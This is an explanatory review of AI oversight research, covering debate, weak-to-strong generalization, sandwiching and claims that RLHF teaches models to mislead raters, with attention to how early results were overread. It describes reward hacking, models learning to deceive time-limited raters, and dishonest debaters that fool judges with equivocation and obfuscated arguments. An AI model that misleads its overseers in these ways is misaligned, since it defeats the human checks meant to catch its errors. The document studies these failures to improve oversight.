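# How early results on AI debate and weak-to-strong generalization were overread, and what later experiments showed

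## Scalable oversight, debate and weak-to-strong generalization: the basic ideas

Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to reliably supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the hope in this area has rested on two lines of experiment. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who decides which is right. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reported weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. Both teams worked at OpenAI, and both were responding to a weakness they expected in the usual way of training AI assistants.

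### Why training on human ratings may weaken

Developers usually align language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to get the highest scores it can from the reward model. This works well as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of very complicated code. No rater could say with any confidence whether the code is safe to run or does what the user asked.

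Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognize when done well, so a model can learn them from human ratings. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot judge even a finished and explained answer because its flaw is too subtle to spot, so it is not obvious how RLHF could work.

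Training can amplify raters' mistakes, which makes them a worse problem than noise in the ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. The reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgments, and training then raises the score in any way that works. If well-presented errors get past the raters, training can produce more of them. Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in the scorer.

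It is harder to establish whether ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading in practice. Wen and colleagues reported that it does. They trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and gave paid raters three minutes to judge each one. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent after RLHF, while correctness barely improved. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and found that the reward model had no access to the stories. The code also cut the stories so short for the model in training that some 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough to settle the question, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly but could still learn to sound correct. When they used full stories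 and a newer base model, and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and they found no reward hacking.

They repaired only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human ratings. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. So the case for expecting RLHF to weaken rests more on the reasoning than on this experiment.

### How a debate runs

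In a debate, two AI systems see the same question. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as favoring whichever side said the most useful true thing. One side's win is the other's loss, and each system is trained to win as often as possible. After training, users can skip the debate and take a system's opening answer.

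Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. The second then replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge has to settle only the last point in dispute, without surveying everything else that bears on the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February.

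The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that lies will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie, and honesty becomes the winning strategy. If lying is easier, the same training produces skilled liars. Irving and colleagues treated whether the claim holds as an empirical question for each setting, and their first test was a small image-classification task with no human judge.

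### What to compare a debate with

If a judge reaches the right verdict in 75 percent of debates, that figure means little until we know how the judge would have done without debate. Experimenters have used several comparisons, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests them side by side. In direct question answering, the judge answers with no help. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser. The experimenters usually assign that answer, choosing a wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it believes.

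The same debate result can accurately be reported as a gain or a loss, depending on the baseline. A judge who accepts whatever an adviser argues scores 50 percent under assigned consultancy, however much the adviser knows. Under open consultancy, the same judge scores as well as the adviser does, say 85 percent. Without help, the judge might score 65 percent. If the judge scored 75 percent with debate, debate would beat assigned consultancy by 25 points and the unaided judge by 10, but would lose to open consultancy by 10.

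Kenton and colleagues use assigned consultancy to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but they concede that it is probably a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of simple ways to help people judge AI answers, notes published criticism of assigned consultancy as a benchmark and uses open consultancy instead. Open consultancy is also closer to ordinary use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

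Many debate experiments add an information asymmetry, in which the debaters can read a passage that is hidden from the judge. Debate can then be compared with direct question answering, where the judge answers without a debate, either with or without the passage. Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate on such tasks would be debate judges doing much better than judges who answer directly without the passage, and even as well as those who have read it. The first condition is easier to meet, because a judge who cannot see the text will gain from almost anyone who quotes it accurately.

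### Sandwiching

All of these comparisons require a known right answer, but oversight matters most where nobody has one. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to practice for that situation, which she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. The experts only grade the results at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, a group of non-clinicians tries to get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting doctors or medical texts.

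*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a research program with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model, or how they use it, until they are convinced it performs well, and the experts then check whether it does. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that works the first time, without an expert check.

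Their first experiment was a simplified version in which participants chatted freely with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. An existing answer key stood in for the experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the whole story.

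| Percent correct | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, as the team had hoped. But participants learned the correct answer after each question, feedback that no overseer of a superior system would have. The team also excluded one of the five participants in each group, because those two scored far above the rest unaided and above the model. Excluding them preserved the sandwich condition but made it less likely that the study would show cases where the model's help made no difference. On 84 MMLU questions, the participants' pooled vote reached 99 percent confidence, the highest the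 scale allowed, but only 81 percent of those answers were right.

Sandwiching is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software. Non-expert users direct a coding model, and experts take part only in the evaluation.

### How a weak-to-strong experiment runs

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Burns and colleagues replaced the non-expert with a small AI model, which makes the design easy to repeat with any pair of models on any task that has an answer key. They first train the small model, called the weak supervisor, on correct labels and have it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then train a much larger model, called the strong student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they train the same large model on correct labels. Its score, called the strong ceiling, measures how well the model can do the task when taught properly.

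Training rewards the student for copying its supervisor, including the supervisor's errors. The student may still do better than its supervisor because of what it learned in its initial training on a vast body of text. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the weak labels only have to indicate which task is wanted, rather than teach it, and even labels with many errors may do that.

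Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the weak supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 84 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the PGR is (84 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 24/30 = 0.8. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means training on the weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

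PGR does not show the size of the gap. Scores of 88 percent for the weak supervisor, 89.6 for the student and 90 for the ceiling also give 0.8, although the student has gained less than two points. Nor does 0.8 mean that the student is right 80 percent of the time. Calculating PGR also requires the ceiling score, which depends on having correct labels. Nobody will have those for work that nobody can check, so PGR can be measured only in experiments on tasks where the correct answers are known.

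### Four claims, and what overreading means

People can cite a result from any of these experiments in support of four different claims:

1. The effect exists in this set-up.
2. The effect holds for other tasks and for larger gaps in capability between supervisor and system.
3. The method would work on systems beyond human ability.
4. The research direction deserves effort.

Overreading is taking a result as evidence for more than its design could show. The sandwiching experiment, for example, gives decent evidence that people aided by that model beat unaided people on those two tests, though only four participants counted on each. It gives little evidence about other kinds of work, since multiple-choice questions are common on the web and the model had in effect been trained to answer them. Bowman and colleagues concluded that scalable oversight could be studied productively with the models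 of the day, but said outright that their results did not justify relying on the method for systems beyond human ability. Citing the 78 percent as a sign that people can supervise a superior AI by chatting with it is therefore overreading, though the figure is a sound reason to run more sandwiching experiments.

The claims need different amounts of evidence because being wrong about some would do more harm than being wrong about others. A laboratory that gives debate a one in ten chance of working could still sensibly put ten researchers on it for a year. If the idea fails, the laboratory has lost some time and probably learned why. A result suggesting that debate might work is therefore enough to justify the research. But nine in ten would be poor odds for letting debate verdicts steer the training of a system whose work nobody can check, because nobody could tell if the method failed.

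More data of the same kind will not establish the claim about systems beyond human ability, because any experiment with an answer key tests work that somebody could check. Extending the findings to work that nobody can check takes further support, such as results that hold up as the capability gap widens, or a theory of why the effect should persist. It also takes tests in which the system is trained against the judge and so is rewarded for finding the judge's mistakes. Burns and colleagues add that today's models learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, and that knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to draw out.

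Some statements fall between the claims, so their wording matters. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of the paper of the same name, OpenAI said it believed that debate or a similar method "could eventually help" train systems to perform tasks far more advanced than people can manage, in line with human preferences. This claims only a possibility, which is enough to justify research. Claiming that debate would help would have required evidence that nobody had in 2018.

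## The 2018 debate proposal and its image-classification experiment

The paper that OpenAI announced in 2018 is mostly argument. It contains one theorem, which Irving and colleagues present as an analogy, and one experiment with measured results, which used images of handwritten digits. Both the theorem and the experiment favored debate, but under conditions that a debate before a human judge would not meet.

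### Why a short debate might be enough

The reasons for and against an answer form a tree, in which each reason has objections and each objection has replies. For a hard question, the tree is far too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest move, the judge can infer something about the unexplored branches from how that path ends, because a debater with a better branch available would have taken it.

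Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. An amateur cannot tell whether a professional's move was good, but can watch the game to the end and count the score. The program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, with only the rules to determine who had won. Unlike the rules of Go, though, a person judging a debate might pick the wrong winner.

Some features of the debate game look odd but make sense because its purpose is training. If the debater who proposed Alaska for a vacation hears the case for Bali and then thinks of Hawaii, which beats both, it should still lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A fully trained debater would have opened with Hawaii. Both debaters may also open with the same answer, and they should if training works, since both will have settled on the truth. Their rewards still have to be opposed,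 because two debaters rewarded for honesty could agree on a consistent lie. The designers have no separate test for honesty that would expose it.

Debate could fail even if the central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is true. The team also hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy for both sides, that ordinary training would find and keep that strategy, and that the resulting debaters would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. In one training failure they describe, two debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so one can go back to lying and win for a while.

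### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by the computing resources they need. To apply it, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which questions q this judge could settle with help from debaters who have unlimited computing power.

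| Statements by debaters | When the answer is yes | Questions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) is true | P |
| One | Some x makes H(q, x) true | NP |
| Two | Some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every reply y | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many, alternating | Some x₀ works against every x₁, for which some x₂ works, and so on | PSPACE |

P contains the questions the judge can answer alone. NP contains those whose answers the judge can check when given the right evidence, which corresponds to a person rating the output of a single system. PSPACE contains every question an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists generally believe it is much larger than NP. According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate, over polynomially many statements, gives the right answer.

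One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version with the numbers from 0 to 15, six are prime, but Alice claims there are seven, with four in the lower half and three in the upper. Bob says her count for the upper half is wrong. Alice has to split her three, and puts one between 8 and 11 and two between 12 and 15. Bob picks the range from 12 to 15, where only 13 is prime. Alice claims one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to say which of the two is prime. She says 15. The judge checks only that number and finds that it is 3 times 5, so Bob wins.

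The judge checked that Alice's figures added up at each step and tested one number at the end, without counting the primes. Each round halves the range, so a dispute over a million numbers would take only about 20 rounds. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

The example also shows how much the theorem assumes. The judge must add without error, Bob must be able to count the primes himself to know which half contains the false count, and the total must split into parts that the judge can add up again. The team concede that they do not know whether debate can combine several lines of evidence in ways less simple than addition. They also found a weakness in debates about processes that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely unlikely.

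The assumption about Bob proved especially troublesome, because he has nothing to show the judge if he knows that Alice is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. Later experiments with people ran into such arguments, which are called obfuscated arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addresses a related weakness in the original scheme, where the honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps to win. The paper presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

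Irving and colleagues wrote that their complexity arguments "are analogies only". The arguments were meant to show that, in theory, the quality of supervision need not limit what debaters can learn. They inferred that debate would work for very capable systems if the judge's ability were above some threshold, but left open whether people are above it. So the theorem supports the claim that debate would work on systems beyond human ability only if the judge is good enough and the debaters play well enough, and nobody knew whether either condition held. Seven years later, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues still listed among the missing requirements good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough of what the debaters could do.

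### The experiment with handwritten digits

The team thought the language models of 2018 were not good enough for the debates they had in mind, so they used images from MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, white on black. The debaters also needed some advantage over the judge. The team had no systems that reasoned better than people, so they gave the debaters more information instead.

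The judge was a small neural network. The team trained it on correctly labeled images to name a digit from six pixels per image, chosen at random from those that were not black. It was right on 59.4 percent of new images. Another judge, trained on four pixels per image, was right on 48.2 percent. Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

They then left the judge unchanged and had two agents play against each other. Both agents could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. In the main version, each agent declared its digit at the start, and they took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had six. The judge compared only its scores for the two declared digits, and the digit with the higher score won.

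Before each move, an agent ran 10,000 trial continuations of the game and used the judge to score how they ended. This let the liar try out its tricks on the judge in advance, which made the test tougher than one in which it had to guess what would fool the judge. But the team did not train the agents, so the experiment could not show whether training would lead debaters to honesty.

For each image, the agents played one game for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest agent succeeded only if it won all nine. In a harder version, the liar did not have to declare a digit and won whenever the digit the judge scored highest, out of all ten, was wrong.

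| Percent of test images | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge correct, random pixels | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| Honest agent wins, no digit declared | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| Honest agent wins, digits declared | 85.2 | 88.9 |

The debate figures average over games in which the honest agent moved first and games in which it moved second. In the version with declared digits, taking the liar's best result from nine noisy searches gives it some wins by luck, so the team also averaged three games per lie. Without that averaging, the honest agent won 83.8 percent of the time with four pixels and 87.7 percent with six.

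### What the 88.9 percent measures

The figure is the share of test images on which the honest agent wins. The paper's abstract describes it as a boost to the classifier's accuracy. The verdicts did become more accurate, but the network itself did not improve. It received more useful pixels and a narrower question.

The 88.9 and 59.4 figures are largely comparable, even though the unaided judge chose among ten digits and the debate judge between two, because the honest agent had to beat all nine lies. On any one set of pixels, a digit that outscores each of the other nine is also the judge's first choice among ten. Debate's advantage comes from the honest agent's freedom to choose different pixels for each lie. It can reveal the parts of the image that least resemble a 6 when the liar declares a 6, and other parts when the liar declares a 3. When the liar declares nothing, a single set of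 pixels has to rule out every wrong digit.

Declaring digits in advance accounts for 14.5 of the 29.5 percentage points gained with six pixels, and for 25.5 of the 37 gained with four. In the hardest case, with four pixels, no declared digit and the honest agent moving first, the honest agent won 51 percent of the time, less than three points above the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

Irving and colleagues argue that the version with declared digits is closer to the debates they have in mind, in which both sides state their answers before they argue. That seems right, but a digit is an unusually firm commitment. A debater who has declared a 6 cannot later say they meant something slightly different, as people often do with claims made in words.

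Other features of the game also helped the honest agent. Neither debater could show a false pixel, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which true pixels to reveal. The judge had learned from correct labels what digits look like, whereas a person judging a debate on unfamiliar mathematics would have no comparable training. The judge also had no feelings to play on and no prior opinion about the image. Because the agents used no language, they could not argue about what the evidence meant. In ordinary disputes, the two sides often agree on the facts but disagree about what follows from them, and revealing another fact may not settle that.

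The rule that agents could reveal only non-black pixels put the honest agent at a disadvantage. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and the judge was especially prone to mistake a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Without that rule, the honest agent could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black spot where an 8 would be white.

The experiment also leaves open how much of the gain came from having two opposed agents, because the team compared debate only with random pixels. An honest agent choosing all six pixels, the equivalent of open consultancy, would probably have done better than debate, since no pixel would have come from a liar. An agent choosing all six to support a randomly assigned digit would probably have done much worse. The 29.5-point gain therefore shows that a judge does better with pixels chosen by opponents than with pixels chosen at random, but not that debate beats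 other kinds of help.

The result is strong evidence that honesty had the advantage in this game. It held at both pixel counts, with and without declared digits, and against a liar that could test its moves on the judge. It is only weak evidence about other tasks, because the game lacked most of what might make debate fail with people.

### Cats, dogs and the experiments still to do

The team built a website for a version in which people play both debaters and the judge. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. They can say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are, but each can reveal only one pixel in the whole game. This limit is less restrictive than it might seem, because if one debater falsely claims that a certain pixel is green, the other can reveal that pixel and win. Leaving a claim unchallenged therefore amounts to accepting it.

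In the paper's example, the honest debater says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar replies that the green patch is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater points out that grass would continue above and below the rectangle, and the argument narrows until the two disagree about a single pixel.

Irving and colleagues reported from informal games that lying was "extremely difficult" for players who knew the game, and that the honest side usually won. They gave no count of games or wins. In the announcement, they added that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie takes effort. Some of the honest side's success may therefore have come from speed, since a person can describe a real photograph faster than they can invent one. A capable AI system might not be slowed down by having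 to invent details.

The paper leaves formal tests of the game to future work and warns that success with cats and dogs may not carry over to complex moral questions. It proposes debates between people in which the debaters have more time, information or expertise than the judge. It recommends making one side lie, since people may be honest out of habit, which would make the method look better than it is. On questions where people are known to be biased, the researchers suggest measuring whether the bias shrinks as a debate goes from one step to two or three. They also suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement, because a debate has not settled anything if every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end.

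Their biggest worry was the judge. If a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other side may have no argument that changes the judge's mind. The paper suggests remedies such as taking a majority vote among judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges. It might also be enough to know which kinds of question people cannot judge. Little harm follows if debaters admit that a question is too hard, but the team thought successful lies "could be disastrous".

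### How the proposal was announced and received

The paper offers only a "hypothesis" that optimal debate yields honest information far beyond the judge's own abilities, and OpenAI's post describes much the same idea as a "hope". Neither presents the digit experiment as proof that debate would work on systems beyond human ability.

The paper's abstract gives the rise from 59.4 to 88.9 percent without mentioning that both sides had to declare their digits. The post mentions that condition but leaves out the 74.4 percent that the honest agent achieved without it. Anyone who read only the abstract would therefore think the effect depended less on the rules than it did. The overstatement is small and concerns one set-up, and the paper's results table gives all the figures. The post also calls the experiments "quite preliminary".

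Will Knight (2018) covered the proposal for MIT Technology Review on the day it was announced, in *How can we be sure AI will behave?* He wrote that the researchers had tried the idea only on "extremely simple examples" and that real debates needed better technology than existed. His one loose statement, about the website, was that it eventually becomes easier for the observer to tell who is honest, which presents an impression from informal play as an established result.

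The outside researchers Knight quoted mostly discussed whether the idea was worth pursuing. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University thought the work was promising but at an early stage. Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon University found it interesting and "very preliminary". He also raised a possible circularity, since the systems may already need a good grasp of human values to debate questions of value in terms a person can follow. Iyad Rahwan of MIT said that automating argument in natural language was still an unsolved problem. Language models have since removed that obstacle, but judge studies using them have had mixed results, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

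Replies on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in AI alignment, were more detailed and often more skeptical. The user gworley, in *Thoughts on AI safety via debate* (2018), skipped the section on experiments as "mostly irrelevant to my interests" and concluded that debate was unlikely to be useful for alignment. He mainly objected that a debater who finds a better answer halfway through cannot switch to it. The paper's reasoning about fully trained debaters partly answers this, since they would have started with the better answer. But it does not help much with debaters that are still learning, or with questions where even a well-trained debater learns something from its opponent.

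*The Alignment Newsletter #6* (Shah, 2018) highlighted a post by Vaniver, who had played several games on the website. Vaniver became more optimistic about debate but worried that it succeeded on toy examples because they were toys. That response is sensible, since a few games can justify more research but not claims about other tasks.

The most probing objections came in a separate thread, where Irving and colleagues answered some of them. One commenter argued that short debates would favor answers with short justifications. For example, if the task is to write software and the debaters cannot explain why a design is good, they will compete on qualities that are easier to demonstrate, such as speed. Irving agreed that this bias exists but said it could also be called a bias towards answers people can be confident of. He thought the important question was whether it would produce misleading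 answers or only less precise ones.

The same commenter worried about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. An honest debater with limited time will be somewhat overconfident about some of them, and an opponent can look for the worst example and attack only that. Another problem raised in the thread was that one debater could run a long calculation before the debate and lie about the result, knowing that the other had no time to repeat it. Nothing like this could happen in the digit experiment, where both agents had the same image and any revealed pixel was genuine.

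The thread also shows that Irving and his co-authors were not equally confident in the paper. The paper argues that a debater could win by pointing out the other's attempts to manipulate the judge psychologically, and that short statements would make such manipulation harder. One co-author wrote that he was "not sold on debate as a defense" against such attacks. When the commenter asked whether the paper was more optimistic than he was, he called its language "a compromise", though not far from his own view. He still thought that short statements would help, but not that they would solve the problem.

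## Debates between people, 2019 to 2022, and the first null results

The 2018 proposal left open whether people judge debates well enough for the honest debater to win. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argued that only experiments on people could answer this, and that researchers could run them without waiting for better AI. In announcing the paper, Irving and Askell said that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists for it.

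### People in place of machines

Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Judges who give up a bias once somebody points it out could reach answers they would never find alone. But if judges like having their biases confirmed, they will reward debaters for confirming them, and training will produce debaters who do this. On this view, debate would worsen the verdicts of judges below the threshold of ability supposed in the 2018 paper, though Irving and Askell called the threshold only an intuition.

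Irving and Askell took up the 2018 paper's suggestion of debates between people. Two experts would debate a question in their field, with one assigned to lie, and a layperson would judge. The experts would need practice at lying, and the task would need a plausible false answer and some facts the judge could check. If one debater could write out a complete proof within the word limit, researchers would learn little about debate from the experiment.

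Irving and Askell had already tried a few such debates informally, on theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not notice and lost. In another, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who judged it picked the truthful side. They say the transcript of that debate is not real data. Two debates could hardly show whether honesty wins, but the first does show that a debater with a correct argument can lose because of a misunderstanding that nobody notices.

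They worried mainly that experiments would make a flawed method look sound. They thought a failure would be easier to believe, because they expected alignment to become harder as systems improved. If debate failed between people, it would be unlikely to work between machines that argue better than people do.

### The physics debates at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Irving spent the second half of 2019 on debates of this kind. They took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but mislead most people. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The debaters understood the physics well but the judges did not. The team screened later judges to ensure this, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning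 questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

The team originally planned a statistical comparison. Debaters would exchange messages of up to 350 characters, and large numbers of online workers would judge the transcripts. The team would compare these workers' accuracy with that of judges who had seen nothing and judges who had read a single explanation for either the right or the wrong answer. They dropped this plan partly because the online workers rushed. They switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

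The team stopped measuring small differences and set a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They debated each other, looked for ways the liar could win, and changed the rules to prevent them.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each side lists separate claims and objections. The next round covers only one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate |
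| Made claims that were each true but together misleading | Either side can move the debate to the question of which answer those claims support |
| Used a word in two senses | Cross-examination |
| Returned to the same question without end | A debater gives up a little of its score to choose the next topic |
| Claimed too much certainty | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, instead of for wins |

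Cross-examination was meant to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of a term. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the liar used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air together when defending one step, and the ice alone when defending another. Each step was true under the meaning used to defend it, but the argument was valid only if the meaning stayed the same. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the liar from the moment it made the statement. That copy would not know which step was under attack, so it could not choose the convenient meaning. With human debaters, a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point answered instead.

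These changes made debates easier to follow, and the team thought cross-examination helped in practice as well as in theory. But the work produced no accuracy figure to compare with the 90 percent target, and no rule fixed the next problem.

### Arguments too long to check

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is false. This is called an obfuscated argument, and their simplest example uses the number RSA-2048.

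Suppose a debate is about a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found, and the liar claims that it has no prime factors other than itself. The liar picks some number X and offers two steps: there is no factor below X, and there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false, but can't say which without starting to factor the number, which nobody can do. If the honest debater picks a step at random, the liar splits that range in two, and the honest debater faces the same problem again. After ten rounds of splitting, the full argument would contain 1,024 ranges. At most two of them hold a factor, so a judge who examines only one range at the end has at best a 1 in 512 chance of finding a false step.

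Distrusting long arguments does not help the judge, because the honest debater has one too. The honest debater can cite a reliable test that shows a number is not prime without finding its factors, and can prove that the test works. The liar can then reply that some step in that proof is wrong, but that it is impossible to say which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error somewhere. Every step of the honest argument would pass a check, but so would nearly every step of the dishonest one.

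Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is far harder than checking the proof of the test, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. Their physics examples had no such difference for the honest debater to point out. To build such an argument, the liar chooses a smaller claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The liar asserts it, argues that the answer follows from it, and then defends both statements in the same way.

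They also give a version in formal logic, where the odds are exact. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Each can be defended with another pair, which gives four statements, one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, each 99.9 percent likely to be true, even though the claim they support is false.

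Barnes and Christiano doubted that it would be enough for the honest debater to argue that the dishonest argument's whole structure looks suspicious, because an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems. An expert may correctly sense that one way of setting up a problem will get messy, but be unable to prove it to a layperson step by step. For the same reason, honest arguments can grow as unwieldy as dishonest ones. The team wrote out two honest arguments for comparison. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of the final claims to side with the honest debater.

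The evidence for this is a set of constructed examples. As far as the team could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples therefore do not show how often obfuscation would succeed. They are still a serious problem for debate, because an honest debater must be able to beat the best available lie, and a trained debater would look for lies of this kind.

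Barnes and Christiano accordingly called their earlier hope for debate "overly optimistic". They had hoped that it could verify any answer supported by an argument whose steps a person could follow one at a time, even if the whole argument was far too long for anyone to write. With realistic debaters, they now wrote, people could trust essentially only those conclusions that a debater could verify with its own resources. In the complexity analogy, debate reaches the class PSPACE, and cross-examination had extended this to the larger class NEXP, but both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The class corresponding to realistic debaters is MA, which contains, roughly, the questions whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check.

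This greatly lowered the pair's expectations of debate for systems far beyond human ability, though debate might still verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check. They thought many important decisions rest on arguments that are too long and not robust enough to verify this way. They recommended studying possible remedies through machine-learning experiments or theory, which seemed better suited to the purpose than human experiments.

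### Two theoretical replies

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater's computing power but not the dishonest one's. They assume that the debaters can predict human judgments, while the judge has to get them by asking people one question at a time. They prove that the honest debater can win with the judge asking only a fixed number of questions, however long the work under review is.

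The paper's motivating example is a long legal contract. In the simplest form of the idea, one debater produces the full chain of reasoning behind the contract, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks that step. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the reasoning itself, while the number of human judgments stays constant. The paper also has results for human judgments that vary by chance.

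Obfuscation fails here because of the theorem's main assumption, that the honest debater can go through the whole computation and find the bad step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the debaters must be able to produce reasoning, possibly very long, that a human could have confirmed by careful analysis. The theorem therefore reduces the human effort needed to judge arguments that an AI can write out in full, but it leaves the limit that Barnes and Christiano described roughly unchanged. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be quite short in the form an AI uses, yet much too long to produce in steps that a person could judge. Debaters then have to explore the long version by breaking it into pieces, and the natural ways of doing so make obfuscated arguments possible again.

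*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, takes up that case. Its abstract, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a dishonest debater can use little computation and still force an honest opponent to use a great deal. In their remedy, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each and no longer has to know which one is false. The prover must then show that those probabilities are inaccurate.

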